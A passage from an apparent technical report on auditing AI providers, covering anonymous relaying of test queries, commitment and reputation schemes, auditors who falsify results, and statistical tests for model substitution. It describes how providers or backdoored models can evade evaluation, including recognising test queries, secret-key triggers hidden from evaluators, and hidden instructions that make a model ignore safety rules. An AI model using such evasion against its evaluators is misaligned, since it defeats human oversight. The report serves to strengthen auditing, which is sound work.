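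The procedure needs some adjustment for evaluators. Danner and colleagues assume an attacker must control both ends of a path to trace a connection. The provider needs only the entry relay, so relays working with it would let more of the probes through. The tester can avoid this by starting every probe from its own relay, as Danner and colleagues do in a more practical version of their method.

A corrupted relay can also frame honest ones. If it is at one end of the path and notices that the middle relay changes with every connection, it can guess that someone is running a test and choose which probes to drop. Danner and colleagues recommend repeating the tests and using human judgement before removing a relay.

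### Opening half of a relay's links

Mixes, the relays that shuffle packets in batches, can prove part of their work through randomised partial checking, a technique from electronic voting. A mix first publishes a sealed list linking each outgoing packet to an incoming one. A random draw then selects half the links, and the mix opens them so anyone can check that those packets passed through unchanged.

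If the mix replaced $k$ packets, the draw misses each one with probability 1/2, so the mix escapes detection with probability $2^{-k}$. This bound is too optimistic for mixes that re-encrypt packets instead of removing layers. Such a mix can make two different-looking copies of one packet and replace another packet with the extra copy. Each copy's link looks valid on its own, so the draw exposes the fraud only if it opens both links, which happens with probability 1/4. The mix then escapes detection with probability $(3/4)^k$, which for five replaced packets is 24% instead of 3% (own calculations).

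Opening links also reduces anonymity. If three mixes each opened a random half of their links, anyone could follow about 62 of the 500 queries along the whole path. To prevent this, mixes can work in pairs, with the second mix opening links only for packets whose links the first kept secret. Nobody can then follow a packet through both mixes, but observers can narrow it down to half of the batch, so a batch of ten gives about as much anonymity as a batch of five with no links opened (own calculations).

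This check covers only what happens inside the network. It can't show what D sent to the provider or what the provider answered, so it would miss any fault that only an exit relay can commit.

### Receipts and reputation

Receipts are meant to show which relay dropped a missing query. B signs a receipt for A's packet, C signs one for B, and D signs one for C. If the query disappears, each relay has to show the next relay's receipt, and suspicion falls on the first that can't. But C might take the packet and refuse to sign for it. B then couldn't prove that it had delivered the packet, and the others would know only that B or C was at fault.

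The receipts also form a trail back to A. Each relay has to remember which incoming packet belongs to which outgoing one, and a corrupted relay can show these records to the provider. Wagner and colleagues criticise an earlier design, BackRef, for similar reasons. BackRef's relays prove in turn that they were not the source of suspicious traffic, so each has to store a lot of data, and an honest relay that loses its data can't prove its innocence. Evaluators could delete receipts as soon as an answer arrives, which would at least limit how many queries the records expose.

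A reputation system needs no trail if the scores come only from planted checks. PlanetServe keeps such scores for its model nodes but not for the users who relay. In each period, it combines the old reputation $R$ with the average score $C$ from the latest checks:

$$R(T) = 0.4\,R(T-1) + 0.6\,C(T)$$

If the evaluators used this formula for relays, with $C$ as the share of checks passed, a relay that alters 5% of messages would settle at 0.95, hardly worse than an honest one. PlanetServe therefore punishes repeated bad scores much more than it rewards good ones. If more than one of the last five periods was abnormal, it lowers the 0.6 in the formula to 0.35 after two abnormal periods and 0.19 after five. A relay that scored 0.95 and counted as abnormal every time would then settle at 0.30, below the 0.4 at which PlanetServe stops trusting a node (own calculations). The limit for an abnormal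 score is hard to set, because an honest relay might also score 0.95 if the questions are unreliable.

### Seldom's committed probes

An accusation based on a planted check is only as credible as the accuser. An evaluator working for the provider could falsely claim that an honest relay failed, or pass off somebody else's query as a check to get it traced. To reduce the second risk, Seldom makes the tester commit to each check in advance.

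Seldom needs its exit relays to help trace users when the consortium approves a request. A relay that wants to protect a criminal could claim to have lost the necessary key. To find such relays, one of the network's directory authorities, which keep the list of relays, tests them as follows:

1. The authority creates a signing key for the probe. It hashes the key together with the name of the relay, the destination and a time window, which gives a number $p$.
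2. It picks a random number $r$ and records the commitment $C = pG + rH$ on the consortium's ledger. $G$ and $H$ are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. The commitment hides $p$ but prevents the authority from changing it later.
3. It sends ordinary-looking traffic through the relay, signed with that key.
4. It opens the commitment on the ledger and asks the consortium to trace the traffic.
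5. The relay learns that the consortium has approved a request, but not that the traffic was a probe. If it doesn't help, or supplies data that doesn't match the key, it fails.

The authority can trace only traffic signed with the key it committed to, so it can't use a probe to identify a real user. Wagner and colleagues advise the other authorities to run their own probes before they reject a relay, since otherwise one authority could remove any relay by falsely claiming it had failed. They expect a suspected relay to behave well for a while, and recommend probing it more often and at random intervals.

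Wagner and colleagues estimate that probing would use little of the network's exit capacity, less than 1 megabyte per second, if every authority probed every exit once a day. They consider more than one probe a day unrealistic, because the consortium has to spend as long on a fake request as on a real one.

These probes catch relays that refuse to help with tracing, but evaluators would hardly want tracing to be possible. A Seldom network as large as Tor would need up to 636 terabytes to store two years of encrypted identities, and a dishonest majority of the consortium might be able to decrypt them all.

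Before checking D, an evaluator could still publish a commitment to the question, the expected answer, D's name and the time. Afterwards it would open the commitment and show D's signed answer. D could still blame the provider for a wrong answer, so the group should wait for several evaluators to report failures. If at most four of the twenty are corrupt, any five accusers include at least one honest one.

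### When the exit relay uses another model

A paid exit relay can save money by sending queries to a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to commercial models, and found 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, which identifies a model by its answers to selected questions. Of these 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised.

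Some customers who asked for GPT-5 appeared to get GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. Others asked for DeepSeek's reasoning model and apparently got its ordinary chat model. One service seemed to substitute a larger model, answering requests for GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own interface and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

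To estimate how often such tests go wrong, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest endpoints and three that secretly used another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At a 3% error rate, we would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven mismatches (own calculation). Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model supports the suspicion of a swap but doesn't prove it or show what the seller intended.

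A benchmark score may not reveal that one model has been substituted for another. At one reseller, GPT-4o-mini's answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the two models score 44.6% and 42.9%, too close for a short test to distinguish them. The gap is wider on AIME, a mathematics competition, where they score 14.4% and 3.3%.

Zhang and colleagues compared the resellers' answers with answers from the official interfaces, which works only if the provider treats everyone alike. If the provider favours evaluators it recognises, either the provider or the relay could be responsible for a difference between direct and relayed answers. Comparing the exits with one another helps to identify which. If one exit's answers look wrong and the other nineteen agree, the evaluator should suspect that exit. If all twenty agree with one another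 but not with the direct answers, the provider is more likely to be responsible.

Even then, the group should confirm a result before accusing anyone. If it tested all sixteen honest exits once each, with a method that wrongly flags 3% of honest exits, it would have a 39% chance of wrongly flagging at least one (own calculation).

### PlanetServe's committee rules

In PlanetServe, the committee of verification nodes tests the model nodes, so a dishonest committee member could ruin an honest operator's reputation or protect a dishonest one. The committee works in rounds, and its rules limit what any single member can do:

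1. At the end of a round, the outgoing leader proposes which model nodes to test next and which prompt to send to each. The committee agrees on the list. Each node gets a different prompt, so operators can't share answers.
2. A verifiable random function picks the next leader. It works like a lottery in which everyone can check the draw, so no member can appoint itself.
3. The new leader sends the prompts through the anonymous network, collects the signed answers, scores them and sends everything to the other members.
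4. Each member checks the prompts, signatures and times against the agreed list. If something doesn't match, the committee abandons the round and gets a new leader.
5. Each member also scores the answers with its own copy of the model. A new reputation takes effect only if more than two-thirds of the members sign it.

These rules catch a leader who swaps a prompt for a harder one, because the node's signed answer includes the prompt it received. They also catch a leader who edits an answer. If the leader does nothing, the round fails and somebody else takes over.

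A missing answer is harder to judge because the model node may have ignored the prompt, a relay may have dropped it, or the leader may have suppressed the reply. The leader can report the answer as invalid, but that report alone doesn't lower the node's reputation. The other committee members then send the node their own new prompts. The node loses reputation only if more than a third of the committee reports invalid answers. If more than two-thirds get valid answers, the committee treats the leader as malicious.

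The one-third rule matches PlanetServe's assumption that fewer than a third of the members are corrupt, so any group of accusers larger than a third includes someone honest. But an honest member can make a mistaken accusation if their message gets lost. In a committee of seven, three reports are enough, so two liars and one mistaken honest member can meet the threshold. If 3% of relays fail, PlanetServe loses about 4% of messages, and the chance that at least one of the five honest members loses theirs is 19%. If each member tried twice, the chance that any of the five lost both messages would be below 1% (own calculations, assuming independent failures).

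### A committee member who warns the operator

Agreeing on the prompts in advance creates another weakness. Every committee member sees the list before the test, and any of them can send it to the operator of a model node. The operator can then use the genuine model for those prompts and a cheaper one for everything else. The leader follows the rules, the signatures are valid, and the honest members approve a good score. The anonymous network doesn't prevent this, because the operator recognises the prompts without knowing who sent them.

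One corrupted member is enough for this. If the evaluators drew a committee of seven at random from the twenty, it would have an 85% chance of including at least one of the provider's four allies (own calculation).

The main text of Fang and colleagues' paper considers compromised verification nodes that give users wrong information or submit false results, but not ones that leak upcoming prompts. They propose checking committee members' credentials, choosing members from different places and organisations, and replacing them regularly. This makes it harder to corrupt several members, but it can't stop a corrupt member already on the committee from leaking prompts.

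Hash commitments would solve part of the problem. The outgoing leader could publish only a hash of each prompt combined with a secret random value, then reveal the prompt and the value after the answers arrive. The random value would stop an operator from checking guesses about the prompt against the hash. The new leader still couldn't swap a prompt undetected, and most members would no longer see the prompts early.

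But the outgoing leader, who writes the prompts, and the new leader, who sends them, still have to know them. If two of the seven members were corrupt and the two leaders were different people, at least one leader would be corrupt in 52% of rounds (own calculation). Under the current rules, the two corrupt members could leak the prompts in every round, so the commitments would roughly halve the share of rounds in which prompts could leak.

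A better remedy would be for each member to write its own prompts, publish their hashes, send the prompts itself and reveal them afterwards. The two corrupted members could then warn the operator about only their own two-sevenths of the prompts. In the Llama 3 example, where the true score is 62.8% and a leak of the whole list would raise it to 78.2%, the committee would measure 67.2%. Members could also see that something was wrong by comparing results, since prompts from the corrupted members would score about 78% and the others about 63% (own calculations).

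PlanetServe already lets members send their own prompts when an answer is missing, so this would extend an existing rule. It would add work for the model nodes, and PlanetServe has only the leader contact them to keep that work down.

### Evaluators who report false results

When several evaluators combine their results, one can skip the test and make up its numbers. The others can't check without seeing its questions, which it may have good reasons to keep private. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents AUDITOPUS, a system designed for this problem.

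AUDITOPUS measures whether a language model treats two groups of people alike when it makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a comment is toxic. Each auditor counts how many questions it asked about group A, how many of those got a yes, and the same two numbers for group B. Adding up everyone's counts gives the difference in the rate of positive decisions:

$$\text{DP} = \frac{y_A}{n_A} - \frac{y_B}{n_B}$$

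Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the total numbers of questions that all the auditors asked about each group, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the numbers of those questions that received a positive decision. The auditors call the model fair if DP lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

Adding the counts works better than averaging each auditor's result, because the auditors ask different kinds of questions. A hospital and an employer may see very different rates even if both are honest. These differences also make liars hard to spot, because discarding results that differ from the majority removes honest but unusual ones too. In one experiment where everyone reported only once, two liars joining twenty honest auditors were enough to make an unfair model look fair.

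#### Comparing each auditor with its own past

AUDITOPUS therefore divides the audit into rounds. In each round, every auditor asks a fixed number of questions (300 in the experiments) and sends its signed running totals to a few neighbours, who pass them on. An honest auditor draws its questions at random from the same private collection, so its results should stay similar from round to round.

For each new report, the others calculate how far three numbers are from what the auditor's earlier reports predict. These are the share of questions about group A and the rate of positive decisions in each group. They measure the distances in standard deviations, take the largest, cap it at 8 and call it $S$. The report then counts with weight

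$$w = \frac{1}{(1+S)^2}$$

A report one standard deviation from the prediction gets a weight of 1/4, and one at the cap gets 1/81. The weight never changes afterwards, so a liar can't restore an old report's weight by behaving well later. Each auditor's first report gets full weight because there is nothing to compare it with.

Biswas and colleagues tested this against liars who don't query the model at all. In the first round, the liars report that half of the decisions in each group were positive. In every later round, they report whichever counts would bring the total closest to zero. If the model favours group B, for example, a liar may claim that all 150 of its questions about group A got positive decisions. That count is about 12 standard deviations above the liar's neutral first report, so the new report gets the minimum weight.

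#### Results with up to 49% liars

Biswas and colleagues ran experiments on two public datasets. Qwen2.5-7B classified online comments from Civil Comments as toxic or not, and Llama 3.1 8B identified people's occupations from short biographies in Bias in Bios. For each dataset, the researchers chose one very unfair case, one moderate case and one close to fair. They combined 20 honest auditors with up to 19 liars (49% of the group) and ran each setting 20 times. Every liar submitted an estimate of zero, and the final result was the median of all the auditors' estimates.

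The table shows how often an unfair model passed as fair on Bias in Bios, averaged over liar counts from 1 to 19. The median and trimmed mean are standard ways to limit the influence of extreme reports.

| Case (true DP) | No defence | Median | Trimmed mean | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unfair (−0.272) | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate (−0.148) | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| Near-fair (−0.063) | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |

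Even with 19 liars, AUDITOPUS never passed the very unfair or moderate model. It never passed the near-fair model with three liars or fewer, but did in 20% of runs with 19. A shift of only 0.013 would make that model look fair, so small errors matter. The median and trimmed mean did badly, partly because the auditors' questions differed so much. Even with no liars, the median passed the moderate model in 15% of runs and the trimmed mean in 20%.

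These results depend on how the liars behave. Biswas and colleagues assume that each liar works with the provider but not with the others, whereas the four in the twenty-evaluator example could easily coordinate. Their liars also keep changing their numbers, which the check is designed to detect. A liar could instead invent a fixed set of answers and sample from it in every round, just as an honest auditor samples from real ones. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that consistent attackers can evade checks based on past behaviour, but argue that such attackers could no longer respond to the honest reports.

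A provider that knows how unfair its model is may not need to respond. In the moderate case, with sixteen honest auditors and four consistent liars of equal weight, the liars could bring the total into the fair range by each reporting a gap of about 35 points in the opposite direction. For the very unfair model, they would need about 84 points, which would be harder to believe. A liar that repeated the same numbers in every round would have even more influence, because it would get almost full weight, while random variation would leave an honest auditor with an average weight of about 0.22 (own calculations, assuming equal numbers of questions about both groups). AUDITOPUS would need a further check for suspiciously regular reports.

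The method also needs a lot of data. The moderate case used almost 95,000 biographies. The sixteen honest evaluators in the running example have about 31 queries each, too few to build a useful history.

#### Known to one another, unknown to the provider

AUDITOPUS works only if auditors know one another's identities. They approve each new member to keep out false identities, and each auditor signs its reports under a lasting name so that the others can compare them with its earlier ones. Auditors can still hide from the provider, because the name is attached to their reports, not their queries. Evaluator A can tell the other evaluators that 40 of its 150 questions about a group got a yes, without revealing which questions it asked or which exits delivered them.

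In AUDITOPUS, Biswas and colleagues assume that the provider can't tell audit queries from ordinary ones. Anonymous routing can make this assumption more plausible by having ordinary customers relay the audit queries.

The reports can still reveal who sent the questions. If A's questions share a template, the provider can group them without knowing whose they are, count the positive decisions in the group, and compare the totals with the signed reports that its four allies receive. With a few hundred questions per round, two evaluators would rarely report the same four numbers, so a match would probably identify A. Biswas and colleagues mention that it would help if auditors added random noise to their counts, or if they ran the checks and added up the totals by secure multi-party computation, which lets a group calculate a result together without showing one another the inputs.

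## What anonymous queries can show about a provider

Suppose the relays pass on every query faithfully and the evaluators report their results honestly. The evaluators then have two sets of answers from the provider, one to queries sent under their own names and one to queries sent through ordinary customers' accounts. If the provider favours evaluators, the two sets should differ. Chance and the normal workings of a commercial service can also make them differ, so the evaluators have to plan the comparison before they send any queries.

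### Comparing named and anonymous queries

The evaluators decide what to measure, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. They draw prompts from a single collection and flip a coin for each one. If it lands heads, they send the prompt from an account that the provider knows belongs to an evaluator, and if it lands tails, they send it through relays. Someone who doesn't know which group each answer came from then marks it as a refusal or not. Because the coin flips assign the prompts at random, neither group should contain more of the difficult ones, except by luck.

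The anonymous group of queries has to reach the provider through ordinary customers' accounts. Otherwise, a provider that knows the evaluators' accounts could treat both groups equally well.

Suppose the model refuses 26% of harmful requests from known evaluators but only 20% from everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the evaluators need this many queries in each group:

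$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.1924)}{0.06^2} \approx 770$$

That makes about 1,540 queries in total. The 500 in the running example, split into two groups of 250, would have only a 36% chance of detecting the six-point gap, though they could reliably detect a gap of about eleven points. They would be more than enough to detect the 15-point gap in the Llama 3 example, which takes about 135 queries in each group (own calculations).

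Sending each prompt both anonymously and under the evaluator's name can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the model always made the same decision about the same prompt, about 130 pairs would reveal the six-point gap. If its decisions about the same prompt were unrelated, the evaluators would still need about 770 pairs (own calculations). The anonymous copy should go first, because a provider that sees a prompt under an evaluator's name can watch for the same text from other accounts.

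A null result is harder to interpret than a difference. With 770 queries in each group and a refusal rate of 20% in both, the 95% margin of error is about four points, so a smaller gap could still exist. The provider may also have recognised some of the anonymous queries. If it recognised half and answered them as it answers evaluators, the six-point gap would shrink to three, and the evaluators would need about 3,200 queries in each group to detect it. If it recognised 90%, they would need about 83,000 (own calculations). Corrupted exit relays that warn the provider would also shrink the gap.

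### Innocent reasons for a difference

A statistically significant gap shows that the two groups got different treatment, but the provider may not have intended to favour evaluators. The table lists some harmless causes and ways to control for them.

| Cause | How it could produce a gap | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Region | The provider uses different filters or servers in different countries | Use accounts from the same countries in both groups |
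| Account tier | Free, paid and business customers get different models or default instructions | Use the same tier and interface, and set every available option explicitly |
| Staged release | A new version reaches some accounts before others | Use several accounts in each group |
| Serving changes | The provider changes its software or moves traffic to other servers | Alternate between the groups throughout the test |
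| The exit account | Saved memories or personal instructions affect the answers | Turn them off |

Changes in how a provider serves a model can be hard to distinguish from cheating. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider might reroute requests to a different version of a model because the advertised one is overloaded. Customers would still get something other than what they paid for. But if evaluators sent all their named queries in the morning and all their anonymous ones in the evening, they could mistake the effects of heavy evening traffic for special treatment of the named queries.

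Staged releases cause a different problem, because the provider assigns versions to accounts, not to queries. Suppose one named account scores higher than all nineteen exit accounts. If versions were assigned at random, this would happen by chance one time in 20, however many queries each account sent. With three named accounts and seventeen exit accounts, all three named accounts would score higher than every exit account by chance only one time in 1,140 (own calculations). Adding accounts can therefore be more useful than adding queries.

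Evaluators could also choose at random which accounts to reveal to the provider. They would start with twenty ordinary customer accounts, measure how the model answers each, then openly register ten of them as evaluators' accounts and measure again. If only the registered accounts' answers changed, region and tier couldn't explain it, since neither had changed. The registered accounts could no longer be used for anonymous testing.

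This kind of comparison can't detect a provider that cheats everyone equally. If the host in the Llama 3 example gave the 8B model to both evaluators and customers, the two groups' answers would match. To check whether the model is the advertised one, the evaluator needs a trusted reference to compare the answers with.

### Scoring answers with a copy of the model

PlanetServe's verifiers use their own copy of the model. A verifier doesn't need the model node to reproduce its copy's answer word for word. It checks how likely its copy would have been to write the answer it received:

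1. The verifier sends a prompt through the anonymous network and gets back an answer made up of tokens $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n$.
2. It gives its own copy the prompt and asks how probable $t_1$ was as the first token. It then adds $t_1$ to the text, asks how probable $t_2$ was, and continues to the end.
3. It combines these probabilities, written $p_1$ to $p_n$, into one score, the inverse of a standard measure called perplexity:

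$$\text{score} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

4. It averages the scores from one period, called an epoch, and feeds the average into the node's reputation. Repeated low averages trigger the penalties described earlier.

The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 would score 0.71 (own example). A weaker model more often produces words to which the genuine model gives a low probability, which lowers the score.

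Fang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to about four bits per parameter, as the genuine model. The dishonest nodes ran Llama 3.2 with either 3 billion or 1 billion parameters, each in two compressed versions. In a first run of 50 prompts, the genuine model generally scored higher, although any one of its answers could still score badly. The researchers then ran 35 epochs of 50 prompts each, with three levels of punishment. The genuine model's reputation separated clearly from the others after the first epoch.

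The dishonest nodes settled at reputations between 0.2 and 0.4 under the mildest punishment, while most fell below 0.1 within five epochs under the harshest. Fang and colleagues chose the harshest setting and stopped trusting nodes below 0.4. Scoring was also fast enough for regular use, since one A100, a common data-centre chip, checked about 21 answers a minute. That is roughly six times the rate needed to check each of 100 nodes 50 times a day (own calculation).

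These were fairly easy cases, because the substitutes had less than half as many parameters as the genuine model. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't distinguish models with statistically similar outputs, which they consider a limitation for benchmarking. Predictable text also scores higher, so a weaker model that sticks to stock phrases might do well, and an honest node could do badly if the prompts allow varied answers, such as poems. A node's reputation settles at its average score, so it stays above 0.4 only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities does too.

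The biggest obstacle for outside evaluators is that the verifier needs the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Anyone can download Llama's weights, so evaluators could run this check on a company that hosts Llama. They have no copy of a closed model such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, so they can't score its answers this way.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a method that needs only two samples of text, one from a trusted reference and one from the API under test. The method tests whether answers from different samples resemble each other as much as answers from the same sample do.

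To measure resemblance, it lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. Call this count $k$. If $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the reference and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the API, the distance between the two is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many pairs. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. It is zero if both samples come from the same model, apart from chance. To judge whether a measured distance is larger than chance would produce, the evaluator can mix the answers together, divide them at random into two new samples, and repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a difference.

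Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. With these 250 answers, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions that had been compressed or given a watermark. Commercial APIs often return plain text rather than tokens, so the evaluator has to compare individual characters, which makes the test weaker. When comparing characters, the test distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini every time and from Llama 3.1 70B in 75% of trials. It detected an 8-bit compressed copy of the 8B model only 7% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected from false alarms.

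Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for versions of Llama, from nine companies, in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed them all. Each test cost less than a dollar, even at the most expensive endpoint. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together, and states that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

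A failed test shows that there is a difference, but not what caused it or whether the answers are worse. For programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between MMD and the difference in accuracy. Some differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The reference can be the API's own answers instead of a set of weights. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an API with itself at an earlier date to detect changes. An evaluator could similarly compare the answers to its named queries with the answers to its anonymous ones. This would work for a closed model and could reveal differences in style or content that leave the refusal rate unchanged, but it would also pick up more of the harmless differences in the table above.

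The method relies on the provider answering test prompts the same way it answers other queries. This is doubtful with the standard prompts, because all 25 open with the same instruction to continue a paragraph, and the evaluator sends each one about ten times. Sending the repetitions through different accounts would hide their source, but the provider could still notice the shared opening and the repeated prompts.

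### One ordinary question at a time

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that avoids repeated prompts. It sends each prompt to the API only once and does the repetition on the evaluator's own copy of the model:

1. The evaluator takes 100 prompts from WildChat, the public collection of real conversations, and gets one answer to each from the API.
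2. Its own copy answers each prompt 100 times.
3. For every answer, the evaluator measures how surprising the words are. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains, so a higher score means a more surprising answer.
4. The evaluator finds where the API's answer falls among the copy's 100 answers to the same prompt. If it is more surprising than 93 of them, its rank is 0.93.

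If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the copy's answers, so the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it runs a weaker model, too many ranks will probably be near 1. A model that writes unusually predictable text would produce too many ranks near 0, so stock phrases would stand out here even though they might pass PlanetServe's check. The evaluator uses a standard statistical test, the Cramér–von Mises test, to decide whether the ranks are spread more unevenly than chance would explain.

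Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent anywhere from none to all of the queries they received to a substitute model. They plotted the test's power against the share of queries sent to the substitute and measured the area under the curve. A test that always caught a substitution would score close to 1, and one that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. The table compares their test with Gao and colleagues' method, using 100 API queries for each.

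| Substitute | Zhu and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |

Neither method reliably detects 8-bit compression, which changes a model's answers very little. Both easily detect hidden instructions that make the model ignore its safety rules, and this matters more to a safety evaluator.

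Zhu and colleagues also tried the methods on commercial hosts. Both methods flagged Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita. They disagreed about Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, which Gao and colleagues' method flagged in every trial and the rank test in 19% of trials. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the flag rate for Gao and colleagues' method fell from 100% to 21%.

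The rank test suits anonymous routing because an evaluator could send each of the 100 prompts from a different customer's account, but it requires the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues chose ordinary prompts to avoid detection, but a provider could still recognize them by matching them to WildChat's published text. The researchers didn't test their method against a provider that knows how it works, and they suggest that such a provider might reroute the prompts most likely to produce unusual ranks.

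### When the provider mixes two models

A provider can substitute a cheaper model for only some queries. Cai and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' method on a mix of answers from a full-precision Llama 70B model and its 8-bit version. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more than its false alarm rate. With smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when the provider replaced every answer.

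The other methods that Cai and colleagues tried had trouble with compressed models too:

- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing, with accuracies of about 50%.
- Asking the model what it is revealed its family at best. Questions about its size or compression got correct answers less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction could often make it claim to be another model.
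- Benchmark scores barely changed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU and its 8-bit version 77.84%. An evaluator would need about 250,000 questions in each group to detect a gap that small (own calculation), many times more than the exam contains.
- Setting the API to pick the most likely token at every step should make the answers reproducible, but none of the services' answers to 100 prompts exactly matched those of a local copy. Different software and hardware can cause such mismatches even when the model is the same.

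Log probabilities gave a stronger signal because they are very sensitive to changes in the model's weights. But they also vary slightly with software and hardware, and the evaluator needs its own copy of the model for comparison. A provider can also stop reporting them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-based method works reliably for all models against a determined provider.

The substitutions that are hardest to detect with anonymous queries are also the ones that harm customers least on average. A provider that sends 20% of its traffic to Llama 3 8B instead of 70B would lower its average MMLU score from 78.2% to 75.1%. Detecting that takes about 3,000 questions in each group, compared with 135 for a complete swap (own calculations). The provider also saves only a fifth as much as it would with a complete swap. Even when the average loss is small, the harm can be serious if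 the substitution mostly affects one group of customers or one kind of question.

### What no amount of sampling can rule out

All these tests fail if the provider recognises every test query and sends it to the genuine model, as in benchmark evasion. The evaluator's answers then come from the advertised model, so no calculation can find anything wrong with them. *Trust from afar* (2026) makes this point about API testing in general, arguing that no statistical test can by itself rule out switching during an audit. Anonymous routing makes test queries harder to recognise, so that more of them reach whatever model customers get, but it doesn't make the statistics any stronger.

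The same paper reports experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in which the choice of questions mattered more than the kind of tampering. One program switched models to pass tests made up of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. A model with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, passed every ordinary set of questions, but a probe designed with the trigger in mind exposed it in one query. An evaluator of a commercial model usually doesn't know what the trigger would be.

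A provider can also switch models after the test. To catch that, evaluators would have to keep sending queries. If they spread 500 anonymous queries over a year, they would have about 42 a month. Comparing one month with the next would give them only a 35% chance of noticing a switch from Llama 3 70B to Llama 3 8B (own calculation).

Rare behaviour is hard to find even if the provider recognises nothing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves safely except on certain inputs, which make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the evaluator's queries. If the evaluator draws its queries at random, the first such input appears after $1/\varepsilon$ queries on average. The chance that $m$ queries miss them all is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so to keep that chance below $\eta$ it is enough to send

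$$m \geq \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

An evaluator needs 1,000 queries on average to see a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand queries, 2,996 for a 95% chance of seeing it and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The 500 queries in the running example would have a 39% chance. If they revealed no failures, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.6% of similar queries cause one (own calculations). These figures assume that the evaluator recognises the failure when it appears, which is reasonable for instructions to build a weapon but not for a single mediocre answer from a cheaper model.

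The problem gets worse if customers ask different questions from evaluators. Srivastava writes $\delta$ for the share of customers' queries that trigger the unsafe behaviour and $L$ for the extra harm it causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. However the evaluator analyses its $m$ answers, its estimate of the risk to customers will in the worst case be wrong by an average of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

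Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 test prompts but in one of every ten prompts from customers, and $L = 1$. With 500 queries, 95% of tests would miss the trigger, and the average error would be at least 2.4 percentage points when the true risk is either zero or 10%. A random sample of about 30 customer prompts would have a 95% chance of including the trigger (own calculations). Recruiting customers as relays could therefore hide the test's source and, if they also contributed prompts, improve the test.

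Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case. Srivastava constructs models whose triggers are scattered so randomly that every new question has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting one, whatever the evaluator has learned. Triggers in real models may be less randomly scattered, and an evaluator who adapts the questions could then do better than random sampling.

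Srivastava also describes a trigger that evaluators could practically never guess. It depends on a secret key that only the deployment environment holds, so every customer's query activates the unsafe behaviour while an evaluator without the key sees a safe model. The proof assumes that the evaluator's queries don't pass through that environment. If a provider's servers added the trigger to traffic from ordinary accounts, a test query relayed through a customer's account would get it too, and the evaluator would see the unsafe behaviour without knowing the key.

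## Hiding the questions or verifying the model instead

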